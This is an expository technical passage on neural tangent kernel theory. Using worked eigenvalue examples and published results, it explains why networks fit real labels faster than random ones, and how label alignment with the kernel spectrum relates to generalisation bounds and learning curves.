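Suppose ten training inputs form two clusters of five, A and B. The kernel matrix has 1 on its diagonal, 0.9 for two different inputs in the same cluster, and 0 for inputs in different clusters. The two-layer ReLU network has this kernel, up to a factor of two, when inputs are 13.5 degrees apart within a cluster and 90 degrees apart across clusters.

The pattern with 1 on all of cluster A and 0 on cluster B is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 4.6, because multiplying it by K gives 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6 for every input in A and 0 for every input in B. The matching pattern for B has the same eigenvalue. A pattern with 1 on one input in A, −1 on another, and 0 elsewhere has eigenvalue 0.1. Multiplying it by K gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the first input and −0.1 for the second, and the two contributions cancel for the other three inputs in A. Every pattern that adds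 up to zero within each cluster also has eigenvalue 0.1. Each cluster has four independent patterns of this kind, so there are eight slow directions and two fast ones.

The learning rate must be below 2/4.6, or about 0.43. With η = 0.2, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 along the fast directions and by 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 along the slow ones.

If the labels are +1 on all of A and −1 on all of B, they lie entirely along the fast directions. If the outputs start at zero, the error falls to 8% of its initial value after one step and to 0.64% after two.

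Now suppose A has three labels of +1 and two of −1, while B has one +1 and four −1s. The average label is 0.2 in A and −0.6 in B. The part of y that is constant on each cluster has squared length 5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.6² = 2, out of a total of 10. A fifth of the squared length therefore lies along the fast directions, which is the share expected by chance. The relative error after k steps is

√(0.2 × 0.08²ᵏ + 0.8 × 0.98²ᵏ)

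| Steps | Error, one label per cluster | Error, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 8% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 86% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 73% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 33% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 12% |
| 223 | almost 0 | 0.99% |

Mixed labels take longer to fit because the network first learns a cluster's average label, and then takes over 200 steps to learn how the cluster's members differ. With one label per cluster, the first step moves each output 0.92 of the way to its label. With mixed labels, the first step raises the outputs for the three inputs labelled +1 in A to 0.20, but it also raises those for the two inputs labelled −1 to 0.16.

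The ratio between the two training times depends heavily on the stopping rule. Reaching 1% error takes 2 steps in one case and 223 in the other, while getting the sign of every output right takes 1 and 24. The threefold gap on CIFAR-10 compares the number of epochs needed to reach a given accuracy, so it is closer to the sign criterion.

The speed gap also depends on the learning rate. The value that fits the slowest direction in the fewest steps is 2/(4.6 + 0.1), about 0.426. At that value, each step multiplies the fast pieces by −0.957 and the slow ones by 0.957. The fast pieces now overshoot at every step, so both sets of labels need 106 steps to reach 1% error. Arora and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring a small learning rate. In a real spectrum, with many eigenvalues between the extremes, a rate this large would slow down only the few directions with the largest eigenvalues.

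The example also shows why the starting outputs need to be small. If they add a slow piece only 5% as long as the label vector, the labels with one value per cluster need 80 steps instead of 2 to reach 1% error.

Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, analysed kernels of this form with any number of equal-sized classes and a kernel value between classes that can be nonzero. They found that the average error over the whole training set shrinks fastest, then the differences between class averages, and last the differences between examples of the same class. In the ten-input example, raising the value between clusters A and B from 0 to 0.5 makes the three eigenvalues 7.1, 2.1 and 0.1. Labels of +1 on A and −1 on B now lie along the direction with eigenvalue 2.1 and need 9 steps, because training on each cluster moves the other's outputs in the wrong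 direction. Seleznova and colleagues based their model on kernels that had acquired blocks matching the classes during training, whereas the blocks in the ten-input example come from the inputs alone and are there from the start.

### Why random labels spread over every direction

Let each label in the vector y be +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin, and let v be any vector of length 1 chosen without looking at the labels. Expanding (v·y)² gives terms vⱼ²yⱼ², which add up to 1, and cross terms vⱼvₗyⱼyₗ, which average to zero because different labels are independent. The average of (v·y)² is therefore 1.

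The eigenvectors of a fixed kernel depend only on the inputs and the network, so this applies to all of them. On average, each of the n directions receives 1/n of the squared length of random labels, whatever the architecture. Putting these equal shares into Arora and colleagues' formula gives

average squared error, as a fraction of its starting value = (1/n) × sum over i of (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ

This is an unweighted average over the whole spectrum, so when most eigenvalues are small, most of its terms shrink slowly. Real labels can be fitted faster than random ones if more of their weight lies on the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and measurements on image datasets show that it does.

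Individual random labellings differ little from the average when n is large. With 10,000 images, the top 100 directions receive about 1% of the squared length, give or take 0.14 percentage points. Arora and colleagues computed these projections for random labels on MNIST and found them close to uniform. With only ten inputs, labellings vary more. Of the 1,024 possible labellings in the two-cluster example, four are constant on each cluster and take 2 steps to fit, while the other 1,020 take between 200 and 227.

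Random labels spread evenly across the directions only if they average to zero. If a network has one output for each of ten classes, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, random targets average 0.1. About a tenth of their squared length then lies along the constant pattern, which on MNIST is close to the direction the network fits fastest, and the rest still spreads evenly.

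Each term in the average falls by less at every step than at the one before, so the loss must fall fastest at the beginning. This conflicts with the delayed fall in the loss that Zhang and colleagues saw on random labels. The conflict remains even though they used cross-entropy, because the loss of a linearised model trained with small full-batch steps also falls more and more slowly under cross-entropy. A fixed kernel can therefore explain why random labels take longer to fit, but not the delay at the start of those runs.

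### Gradients that add up or cancel

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) explained the slowdown without eigenvectors. The gradient of the loss is the sum of the gradients of the individual examples. If similar examples have similar gradients, the sum is largest in directions that help many examples at once, so training moves the parameters furthest in those directions. Chatterjee proposed this mainly to explain why trained networks do well on new data, but it also affects how fast they fit their labels.

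A small step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the total gradient g. If gᵢ is the gradient from example i, then

‖g‖² = the sum over all pairs i, j of gᵢ·gⱼ

Suppose the n gradients all have length 1. If they are at right angles to one another, only the n terms with i = j are nonzero, and the total is n. If they are identical, the total is n². Random labels make the gradients less alike, so the loss should fall more slowly.

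Chatterjee illustrates this with two examples whose gradients each have two equal components, one shared and one specific to that example. Suppose each component has length 1. If the labels agree, the shared component doubles when the gradients are added, and the squared length of the summed gradient is 2² + 1 + 1 = 6. If the labels disagree, the shared components cancel, and the squared length is 1 + 1 = 2. The kernel matrix for these two examples has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the same as in the earlier two-image example, and the ratio of 6 to 2 equals the ratio of its eigenvalues, 3 and 1.

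The connection holds for any number of examples. With squared loss, gᵢ is the residual rᵢ times the derivative of output i with respect to the parameters. Therefore gᵢ·gⱼ = rᵢrⱼKᵢⱼ, and

‖g‖² = the sum over all pairs of rᵢrⱼKᵢⱼ = the sum over all directions of λᵢcᵢ²

The gradients of two similar examples add up if their residuals have the same sign and cancel if the signs are opposite. In the ten-input example, ‖g‖² at the start is 46 for one label per cluster and 10 for the mixed labels. Ten gradients of length 1 at right angles would also give 10. The similarity of the inputs doesn't increase ‖g‖² for the mixed labels, because the contributions from pairs whose labels agree and pairs whose labels disagree cancel exactly.

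For very short steps, the loss therefore begins to fall 4.6 times as fast with one label per cluster as with mixed labels. The ratio of total training times is much larger, because soon only the slowly fitted pieces of the mixed labels remain. Calculating that ratio requires the eigenvalues and a kernel that stays fixed. Chatterjee does not assume a fixed kernel, and expects the similarity between examples to change as the network trains. His argument therefore applies to more networks, but it describes only the current step and does not predict how many steps training will take.

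Chatterjee tested the prediction on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 ReLUs and randomly permuting the labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training examples. The network reached 100% training accuracy in all five cases, but took longer to reach any given accuracy as the noise increased. With more noise, the loss also fell more slowly early in training, which implies a smaller total gradient. Chatterjee attributed this to the gradients of different examples being less similar, assuming that the individual gradients were equally large at the start in all five cases.

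## Why do real labels lie along the directions that are fitted fast?

Real labels lie mostly along the fast directions because similar images tend to share a label, and the kernel has large eigenvalues for patterns that give similar inputs similar values.

### Measured label alignment

Arora and colleagues measured the alignment on the same two-class datasets they used to test the slowest direction, which were zeros and ones from MNIST and airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1, computed the infinite-width kernel matrix, and plotted the size of the label vector's projection onto each eigenvector. The eigenvalues fell steeply. True labels had much larger projections on the top eigenvectors than on the rest, while random labels had nearly uniform projections.

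They then trained a network of 10,000 hidden units on true labels, random labels and the labels constructed along the slowest direction, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. On both datasets, the loss fell fastest for the true labels and slowest for the constructed ones, as the projections predicted.

Marreddy and Liu measured how quickly the projections shrink further down the spectrum. Outside the top few directions, they found that

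(vᵢ·y)² is roughly proportional to λᵢ²

A direction with a tenth of the eigenvalue of another carries only about a hundredth as much of the real labels' squared length. For random labels, the expected amount does not depend on the eigenvalue. The relation for real labels held for a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet-10, and for a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

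Very small eigenvalues are hard to compute accurately, so Marreddy and Liu worked with batches of 100 images and averaged the results over 500 batches. Their relation describes 100 directions at a time and may not extend to the much smaller eigenvalues of a matrix for the whole dataset.

The squared projections of the starting residual were instead roughly proportional to λᵢ, again outside the top few directions. Because λᵢ² shrinks much faster than λᵢ, the labels make up less and less of the residual further down the spectrum, and the rest is the network's random starting output. Much of the slow part of training therefore removes that random output and has little to do with the labels.

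An artificial spectrum gives an idea of how much these differences matter. Suppose there are 100 directions with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, and η = 1. The rate formula then gives these training times:

| Squared length along each direction | Steps until 1% of the squared error is left |
|---|---|
| Proportional to λ², like real labels | 20 |
| Proportional to λ, like the measured residuals | 98 |
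| Equal, like random labels | 153 |

If the network's outputs start at zero, random labels take nearly eight times as long to fit as real ones. If the outputs started at an ordinary size, the gap would be considerably narrower, because training on the real labels would be slower.

### Predicting the loss curve

Putting the relation for the residual into the rate formula makes the predicted loss after t steps proportional to

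tr[(I − ηK)²ᵗK] = the sum over i of (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ λᵢ

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The formula uses λᵢ in place of the initial squared error along direction i, so it can be computed from just the eigenvalues and the starting loss.

This formula followed the measured loss much more closely than the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue. Marreddy and Liu computed K only once, at the start of 200 full-batch steps with a learning rate of 0.01, and got the same result for both kinds of network and on all the datasets. The older bound predicts such slow fitting because it covers the case where the whole residual lies along the slowest direction, and real labels are far from that case.

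They also proved that the loss of a sufficiently wide network stays between two multiples of the trace formula, up to a small error. The proof assumes that the relation between residual and eigenvalue holds in every direction, but their measurements exclude the top few directions, which matter most in the first steps. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−q) with q above 1, the number of steps the theorem gives for reaching a loss of ε grows like (1/ε)^(q/(q−1)), apart from a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue.

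### Why similar images are enough

The sum over pairs of examples that sets the initial speed of training also explains the alignment at the top of the spectrum. If the outputs start at zero and the labels are +1 and −1, this sum divided by n is the average eigenvalue, weighted by the share of the labels' squared length along each direction:

(1/n) × the sum over all pairs i, j of yᵢyⱼKᵢⱼ

In the two-layer ReLU network with images of length 1, every diagonal entry of K is 1/2, so the terms with i = j contribute 1/2 to the average. For random labels the other terms cancel on average. For real labels, pairs from the same class count positively and pairs from different classes negatively. With two classes of equal size, the result is approximately

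1/2 + (n/2) × (average kernel value within classes − average kernel value between classes)

Suppose n = 10,000 and the two averages differ by 0.01. The weighted average is then 50.5 for real labels and 0.5 for random ones, so the loss initially falls about a hundred times as fast on the real labels. For images around 60 degrees apart, a difference of 0.01 means that images of the same class are, on average, only about a degree and a half closer together than images of different classes. This small difference is enough because each image has thousands of others in its class, and their effects add up.

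The second term grows with n, which helps explain why Attri and Guth found a wider speed gap on larger datasets. But their ratio less than doubled when the dataset grew sixteenfold. The total training time also depends on the part of the real labels that lies along slow directions, and the weighted average barely reflects that part.

### Two images that are close together

For the slow directions, Marreddy and Liu start from just two images, separated by a small angle θ. In a very wide network with L hidden layers, and after rescaling, the kernel matrix has rows (1, cos φ) and (cos φ, 1), where φ is the angle between the two images' derivative vectors. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1 + cos φ and 1 − cos φ. For ReLU networks,

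cos φ ≈ (1 − Lθ/2π) cos θ

so the smaller eigenvalue is about Lθ/2π. It is small because the two images have almost the same derivatives, and any parameter change that raises one output raises the other almost equally.

The projection of the labels onto the unit-length slow eigenvector is (y₁ − y₂)/√2. Marreddy and Liu assume that labels change gradually, meaning that the difference between two labels is at most a constant times the distance between their images. The squared projection is then at most a constant times θ², while the eigenvalue is proportional to θ. Halving the angle roughly halves the eigenvalue and divides the limit on the squared projection by four, which gives the exponent of 2.

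This is only an upper limit on the projection. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the classes are clearly separated, two very close images have the same label, and the projection is exactly zero. The argument therefore explains why real labels have little weight on such directions, but it does not show that the weight scales as λ².

For larger datasets, Marreddy and Liu proved that one close pair produces at least one small eigenvalue, and that the squared projection of the labels onto its eigenvector is at most of order θ². They expect more close pairs to produce more such directions, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also doesn't explain the exponent of 1 for the residual. A wide network's initial outputs also change gradually from one image to the next, so the same reasoning would give an exponent of 2 for them.

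### Smooth patterns on circles and spheres

One can work out the whole spectrum if the inputs are spread evenly over a circle or a sphere. The kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenvectors are waves. On a circle they are the sines and cosines of kθ, where θ is now the position on the circle and the frequency k is the number of oscillations in one turn. On a sphere they are the spherical harmonics, the higher-dimensional equivalent of sine waves. Bietti and Mairal (2019) explain in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* that a harmonic's degree k plays the role of a frequency. The degree-0 harmonic is a constant, and the degree-1 harmonics are linear functions of the input.

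Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with a bias, a constant that each hidden unit adds to its weighted sum. On the circle, the eigenvalues for large k fall as 1/k². The time to fit a wave is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so their formula gives these times:

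| Frequency k | Fitting time relative to k = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 8 | 136 |
| 16 | 565 |

Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on 1,001 points labelled with a single wave of frequency k, until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. The number of epochs grew as k^1.94 for both the two-layer network with bias and a network with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a residual network with ten. The deep networks had only 256 units per layer, so the prediction also worked well for networks narrower than the very wide ones it was derived for. With cross-entropy and two classes, the exponent was 2.34. On a sphere in three dimensions, theory predicts k³, and the measured exponents were between 2.74 and 3.13.

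The formula predicts timing less accurately when labels mix several waves. In one demonstration, a network learned the sum of two sine waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 epochs but needed about 22,000 to fit the whole function. The formula predicts this order correctly, but it predicts a ratio of about 15 between the two times, while the observed ratio was 440. The comparison is rough because the 50-epoch figure was based on how the curve looked.

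Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a result that applies to any labels and to inputs from any distribution. They consider only the part of the residual that lies along the leading eigenfunctions, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. After T steps with a suitable learning rate, this part is at most

2(1 − λ)ᵀ × (its starting size) + ε

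where λ is the smallest eigenvalue in the leading group. The required width depends on this λ and not on the smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix. A network that is too narrow for the theory to guarantee a perfect fit can therefore still learn the smooth part of its labels quickly. For inputs spread evenly on a sphere, Cao and colleagues showed that the smooth part consists of the harmonics of low degree.

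In high dimensions, each extra degree is fitted much more slowly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a sphere in 3,072 dimensions has 3,072 independent harmonics of degree 1 but about 4.7 million of degree 2. The eigenvalues of all the harmonics add up to a fixed total, so those of degree 2 must be tiny. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were spread evenly on this sphere, the constant and linear patterns would account for only about 6% of the directions. Random labels would have about 6% of their squared length in those directions, while labels that depend nearly linearly on the image would have almost all of it there.

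The sphere example explains the general pattern, but real photographs are not spread evenly on a sphere, so the kernel's eigenvectors for them are not exactly harmonics. Finding out how well a particular dataset's labels fit the pattern requires measurements like those of Arora and colleagues.

### Early training as a linear model of the pixels

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that networks also fit the linear patterns first for a wider range of inputs. Their linear model, which is much simpler than the linearised network, is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. If the second layer trains too, the model has one extra term for the length of the input.

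The theorem covers two-layer networks with any common nonlinearity. The d coordinates of each input must be linear mixtures of independent variables without extreme values. There must be at least d^(1+α) examples, for some small constant α. If only the first layer is trained, the network needs at least the same number of hidden units, which can be far fewer than the number of examples. Under these conditions, the network and the linear model make nearly the same predictions for a number of steps proportional to (d log d)/η. If the inputs vary by a similar amount in every direction, this is long enough for the linear model to reach its best fit.

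The proof compares the network's kernel matrix with the linear model's. In high dimensions, different inputs are nearly at right angles, and the network's kernel is then close to a multiple of the inputs' dot product plus a constant. The difference between the two matrices is small compared with their largest eigenvalues, so the network and the linear model have the same fast directions. Hu and colleagues don't need to assume that the kernel stays fixed afterwards.

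In one experiment, a network of 256 units was trained on 20,000 synthetic examples, each with 50 coordinates and a label from a smaller nonlinear network. For the first 1,000 steps, its loss was indistinguishable from the linear model's. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network's loss kept falling.

Hu and colleagues also trained a convolutional and a fully connected network, each with four hidden layers, to tell cats from horses in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They split the test error into the part that a linear function of the 192 input values could remove and the rest. For about 1,000 steps, both networks reduced only the first part, just as the linear model did. Shrinking the images removes fine detail, which probably makes a linear description more accurate, but they also report further tests on full-size images.

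The theorem assumes nothing about the labels except that they are bounded, so it also applies to random ones. A linear function of 192 values plus a constant can fit only about 2% of the squared length of random labels on 10,000 images, so a network trained on such labels can make very little progress during this early phase.

### Why noise images are easier than photographs with random labels

Zhang and colleagues found that networks began to fit images of pure noise sooner than photographs with random labels. The difference must come from the spectrum rather than the alignment of the labels, because in both cases the labels have no relation to the images and spread evenly over all the directions.

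In the two-layer ReLU network, the eigenvalues for n images of length 1 add up to n/2. Noise images lie almost at right angles to one another, so this total is spread fairly evenly. For 50,000 noise images with 3,072 independent values and a mean of zero, a standard random-matrix calculation gives about 3,000 eigenvalues between 2.5 and 7 and 47,000 close to 0.25. Photographs resemble one another much more than noise images do, so a few directions account for a large part of the total and leave less for the rest. If those few directions accounted for 80% of the total, the remaining eigenvalues would average 0.1. At the same learning rate, most of a set of random labels would then take about two and a half times as long to fit on photographs as on noise images.

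Murray, Jin and colleagues (2023) measured this difference between spectra in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*. They computed the kernel matrices of networks with 500 units per layer for batches of 200 inputs, either photographs of objects from the Caltech101 dataset or Gaussian noise. Both spectra had one dominant eigenvalue, which comes from a constant term in the kernel. Below it, the eigenvalues fell steeply for photographs and only gradually for noise. Murray and colleagues also proved that, without the constant term, the kernel's spectrum is at least about as concentrated as that of the matrix of dot products between the inputs.

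One prediction of this explanation is that networks should finish fitting noise images sooner than photographs with random labels. The fraction of the error left along a direction, (1 − ηλ)²ᵏ, is a convex function of the eigenvalue λ, so for a given sum of eigenvalues, the average error is lowest when they are all equal. Attri and Guth's measurements agree with this prediction. Their fitted curve gives about 31 epochs to reach 95% accuracy on 50,000 images of random pixels, and about 36 on photographs with random labels. The difference is modest, and none of these studies measured both the spectrum and the training time on the same network, so the size of the difference cannot confirm the theory.

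The second prediction is that, with random labels, the loss should begin to fall at the same speed on noise as on photographs, because the initial speed depends only on the average eigenvalue, which is 1/2 for both. Zhang and colleagues saw the loss begin to fall earlier on noise, which a fixed kernel with squared loss does not explain. They used cross-entropy and practical networks, so the difference could come from the loss function or from a kernel that changes during training.

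### Labels that follow a rule but are slow to fit

Labels can follow an exact rule and still lie along slow directions. In the parity problem, for example, each input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of all the bits. Changing any one bit reverses the label, so every input's nearest neighbours have the opposite label.

Suppose the training set contains all 2ᵈ strings, scaled to length 1. The kernel then depends only on how many bits two strings have in common, and both parity and the value of the first bit are eigenvectors. For the two-layer ReLU network without a bias, the eigenvalues are:

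| Bits | Training examples | Eigenvalue, first bit | Eigenvalue, parity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.167 | 6 |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 0.088 | 91 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 85 | 0.064 | 1,300 |

With 12 bits, fitting parity takes about 1,300 times as many steps as fitting a label equal to the first bit. Even the loss on random labels begins to fall about eight times as fast as the loss on parity, because the average eigenvalue is 1/2. The modular arithmetic in Song and Ye's experiments raises a similar difficulty.

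"Structured" therefore has to mean structured relative to the kernel, which depends on the architecture. In the 4-bit example, the product of any three bits has an eigenvalue of zero, so the linearised network cannot fit it. Similarly, Basri and colleagues found that on the circle, a two-layer ReLU network without a bias cannot represent waves with odd frequencies of 3 or more, even one as simple as cos(3θ). In their experiments, gradient descent made no significant progress on such labels, while it fitted the even frequencies normally. When they added a bias to each hidden unit, the network learned odd frequencies about as fast as even ones.

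Other architectural changes alter the fitting speeds more gradually. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) compared a standard two-layer network with one that multiplies intermediate results, so its output is a polynomial in the input. Both had to learn a mixture of spherical harmonics, and the polynomial network, with 32,768 units, learned the higher-degree harmonics faster.

A kernel can also capture structure that people cannot see. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the photographs became unrecognisable. But the shuffle does not change the dot product between any two images, and the kernel of a very wide fully connected network depends only on these dot products when the images have the same length. Such a network should therefore fit the true labels just as fast as before. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels,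 so shuffling changes its kernel and can make the same labels harder to fit.

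## Do labels that are fitted fast also give better predictions on new data?

Labels that a network fits quickly usually also lead to better predictions on new data, but quick fitting does not guarantee this. For example, halving a linearised model's learning rate doubles its training time but leaves its final parameters and predictions unchanged. In the ten-input example, coin tosses could also happen to produce one of the four labellings that take only two steps to fit. The network would still do no better than chance on new inputs, because their labels would come from new coin tosses.

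Such accidents become extremely rare as the dataset grows. With 100 inputs in two clusters, the chance of one is about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹. Fast fitting is therefore good evidence that the labels depend on the inputs. Arora and colleagues turned this into a limit on test error by using the distance the parameters move during training.

### How far the parameters travel

Suppose a linearised model's outputs start at zero. After k steps the residual is −(I − ηK)ᵏy, so the next step moves the parameters by ηJᵀ(I − ηK)ᵏy. These steps form a geometric series. The sum of (I − ηK)ᵏ over all k is (ηK)⁻¹, where the exponent −1 marks the inverse, the matrix that undoes the original one. The total movement is therefore

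JᵀK⁻¹y

Its squared length is yᵀK⁻¹JJᵀK⁻¹y. Since JJᵀ = K, this simplifies to

squared distance = yᵀK⁻¹y = sum over i of (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ

This is the straight-line distance from the starting parameters to the final ones, and the learning rate has cancelled out. Many other parameter settings would fit the labels equally well. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) point out in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that gradient descent with very small steps ends at the setting closest to the start.

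The time needed to fit a direction is also proportional to 1/λᵢ, so the weights must move farther to fit slow directions. For very small steps, the squared distance they move is exactly four times the area under the training loss curve, plotted against the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

In the ten-input example, one label per cluster gives a squared distance of 10/4.6, or about 2.2, so the distance is about 1.5. The mixed labels, which have the share expected by chance in each direction, give a squared distance of 2/4.6 + 8/0.1, or about 80, so the distance is about 9.0.

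### A bound on the test error

Arora and colleagues proved their bound for the very wide two-layer ReLU network whose first layer alone trains, with small starting weights and enough steps to fit the labels. The loss on each example must lie between 0 and 1 and must not change faster than the output does. With high probability, the average loss on new data is then at most

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n)

plus a smaller term that also shrinks as n grows. Here K is the infinite-width kernel matrix. For labels of +1 and −1, the same expression limits the share of new examples that the network misclassifies. One can compute it from the training data alone, without training a network, and it does not depend on the width.

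Short travel matters because a model that stays close to its starting parameters cannot match arbitrary labels. Let ε be a vector of n coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and let the parameters move by δ, with a length of at most B. The outputs are Jδ, and their average product with the coin tosses is ε·Jδ/n. The best choice of δ makes this B√(εᵀKε)/n. On average, εᵀKε equals the sum of the diagonal entries of K, which is n/2 for this network, so the average product is at most

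B/√(2n)

A perfect match would need a value of 1. If B is much smaller than √(2n), the model can match very little of a random labelling, so a good fit to the real labels is unlikely to be an accident. A standard theorem of statistical learning theory limits the gap between training and test loss to twice this value, plus a small term. Setting B² = yᵀK⁻¹y gives the bound. The full proof must also show that the real network stays close enough to its linearised model.

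The cluster example shows how the bound behaves as the dataset grows. Halving all the kernel values makes the diagonal entries 1/2, as the bound requires. The main term is then:

| Training inputs in two clusters | One label per cluster | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 6.3 |

With one label per cluster, the squared distance stays near 4.4 as inputs are added, so dividing by n makes the bound shrink. With random labels, every new input adds to the squared distance. Arora and colleagues proved that the distance is also bounded for some labels that vary continuously. If the label is β·x for a fixed vector β of length 1, the distance is at most 3. With 10,000 examples, the bound's main term is then at most 0.042. They proved similar limits for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions.

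To test the bound, Arora and colleagues trained networks on two classes of MNIST and two classes of CIFAR-10, replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. The main term of the bound rose with the share of random labels and nearly matched the trend of the test error.

Once many labels are random, only the bound's trend is informative, because its value exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. The eigenvalues of K average 1/2, so their inverses average at least 2. For random labels of +1 and −1, yᵀK⁻¹y is therefore at least 2n on average, which makes the bound about 2 or more. By the same calculation, replacing about 13% of the labels with random ones is enough to raise the bound to 1. A smaller share would be enough on real images, whose kernels have many very small eigenvalues.

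Marreddy and Liu tried to improve the bound by inserting the label alignment they measured. If (vᵢ·y)² = cλᵢ² in every direction, then yᵀK⁻¹y is c times the trace of K. They conclude that the test loss is at most of order tr(K)/n, but they omit the square root in the original bound. For this network, tr(K)/n is always 1/2, regardless of the labels or the number of examples. Any improvement must therefore come from c, and their theorem does not establish how c changes with n.

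### The average test error

An upper bound can lie far above the actual error. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, instead estimated the average error over random training sets. They studied kernel regression, which makes the same predictions as a linearised network that starts at zero and trains until it fits every label:

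f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

The vector k(x) lists the kernel values between the new input x and each training input. To describe new inputs as well as training inputs, the theory uses the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns over all possible inputs. Let μᵢ be the eigenvalue of pattern i. With n training examples, the model on average recovers a share

sᵢ = nμᵢ/(κ + nμᵢ)

of the true function's component along that pattern. The number κ is the same for all patterns and takes the value that makes the shares add up to n. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore need fewer examples, just as they need fewer training steps.

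Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, added label noise. Their formula for the average squared test error, measured against the true function, is

[sum over i of pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)² + σ²γ] / (1 − γ), with γ = (1/n) × sum over i of sᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the squared size of the true function along pattern i, and σ² is the variance of the noise. For a given kernel, the error without noise depends only on the label alignment, which is how the true function is spread over the patterns.

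Suppose a kernel has 100 patterns with eigenvalue 0.005 and a million with eigenvalue 0.0000005, so that each group adds up to 0.5. The formula gives these errors:

| Training examples | Function along the 100 large patterns | Function along the small patterns | Added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 117% | 17% of σ² |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 109% | 9% of σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 2% of σ² |

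The two middle columns give the error as a percentage of the error of a model that always predicts zero. The model learns a function along the large patterns almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, but even 10,000 don't help it learn a function along the small ones. It fits every training label exactly in all these cases.

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory with the NTK of a two-layer network on two MNIST tasks, telling zeros from ones and telling eights from nines. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for the two sets of images, but the labels for zeros and ones had more of their squared length along the top patterns. The test error fell faster for zeros and ones, and the measured curves closely matched the predictions for both tasks. This experiment used kernel regression. Bordelon and colleagues had also trained an actual network on subsets of 8,000 MNIST digits, and its test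 error agreed with both the theory and kernel regression.

The formula comes from approximations and the replica method of statistical physics, not from a rigorous proof, so these tests are important evidence for it. Applying it to MNIST also requires the labels of the whole dataset, including the test images, so the theory explains a learning curve but does not predict it from the training set alone.

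More data can make predictions worse. If a kernel has exactly 1,000 patterns with equal eigenvalues, noise adds σ² to the test error with 500 examples, 9σ² with 900, 10σ² with 1,100 and σ² again with 2,000. Near 1,000 examples, the model has barely enough patterns to fit the noise, so it needs large coefficients that make its predictions on new inputs worse. Canatar and colleagues found a similar peak in test error with a Gaussian kernel on noisy versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

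### Fitting noise without spoiling the predictions

One objection to using distance as a guide to test error is that a network can fit mildly noisy labels exactly, which moves its parameters a long way, and still predict well. For example, noise adds little to the test error of the kernel with a million small patterns.

Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, accept the objection and explain how it happens. They analysed a linearised two-layer network whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of examples n is at least comparable to d but much smaller than d², and the network has many more parameters than examples, its kernel matrix is close to

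K ≈ K_lin + vI

K_lin is the kernel matrix of a linear model of the inputs, and v is a constant that depends on the nonlinearity, equal to 1/4 for the ReLU. The term vI connects each training example only to itself. It lets the network add a narrow correction at each training input, enough to fit whatever the linear part misses, including the noise. A new input is far from all the training inputs, so these corrections hardly affect it. The prediction for it is approximately

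k_lin(x)ᵀ(K_lin + vI)⁻¹y

This is the formula for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Nobody added a penalty here, and Montanari and Zhong call the effect "self-induced" regularisation. With more data, when n is between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹ and not too close to either, the network predicts like ridge regression with polynomials of degree l.

One of their settings has 4,000 examples with 500 coordinates each, a linear true function with variance 1, and noise with variance 0.25. For a very wide ReLU network, their formulas give a squared test error of about 0.043, of which noise contributes 0.027. On the training inputs, the error against the true function is 0.25, because the network has fitted all the noise. The main term of Arora and colleagues' bound would be about 1.6 for these data. A short distance is therefore good evidence that a network will predict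 well, but a long one is not evidence that it will predict badly.

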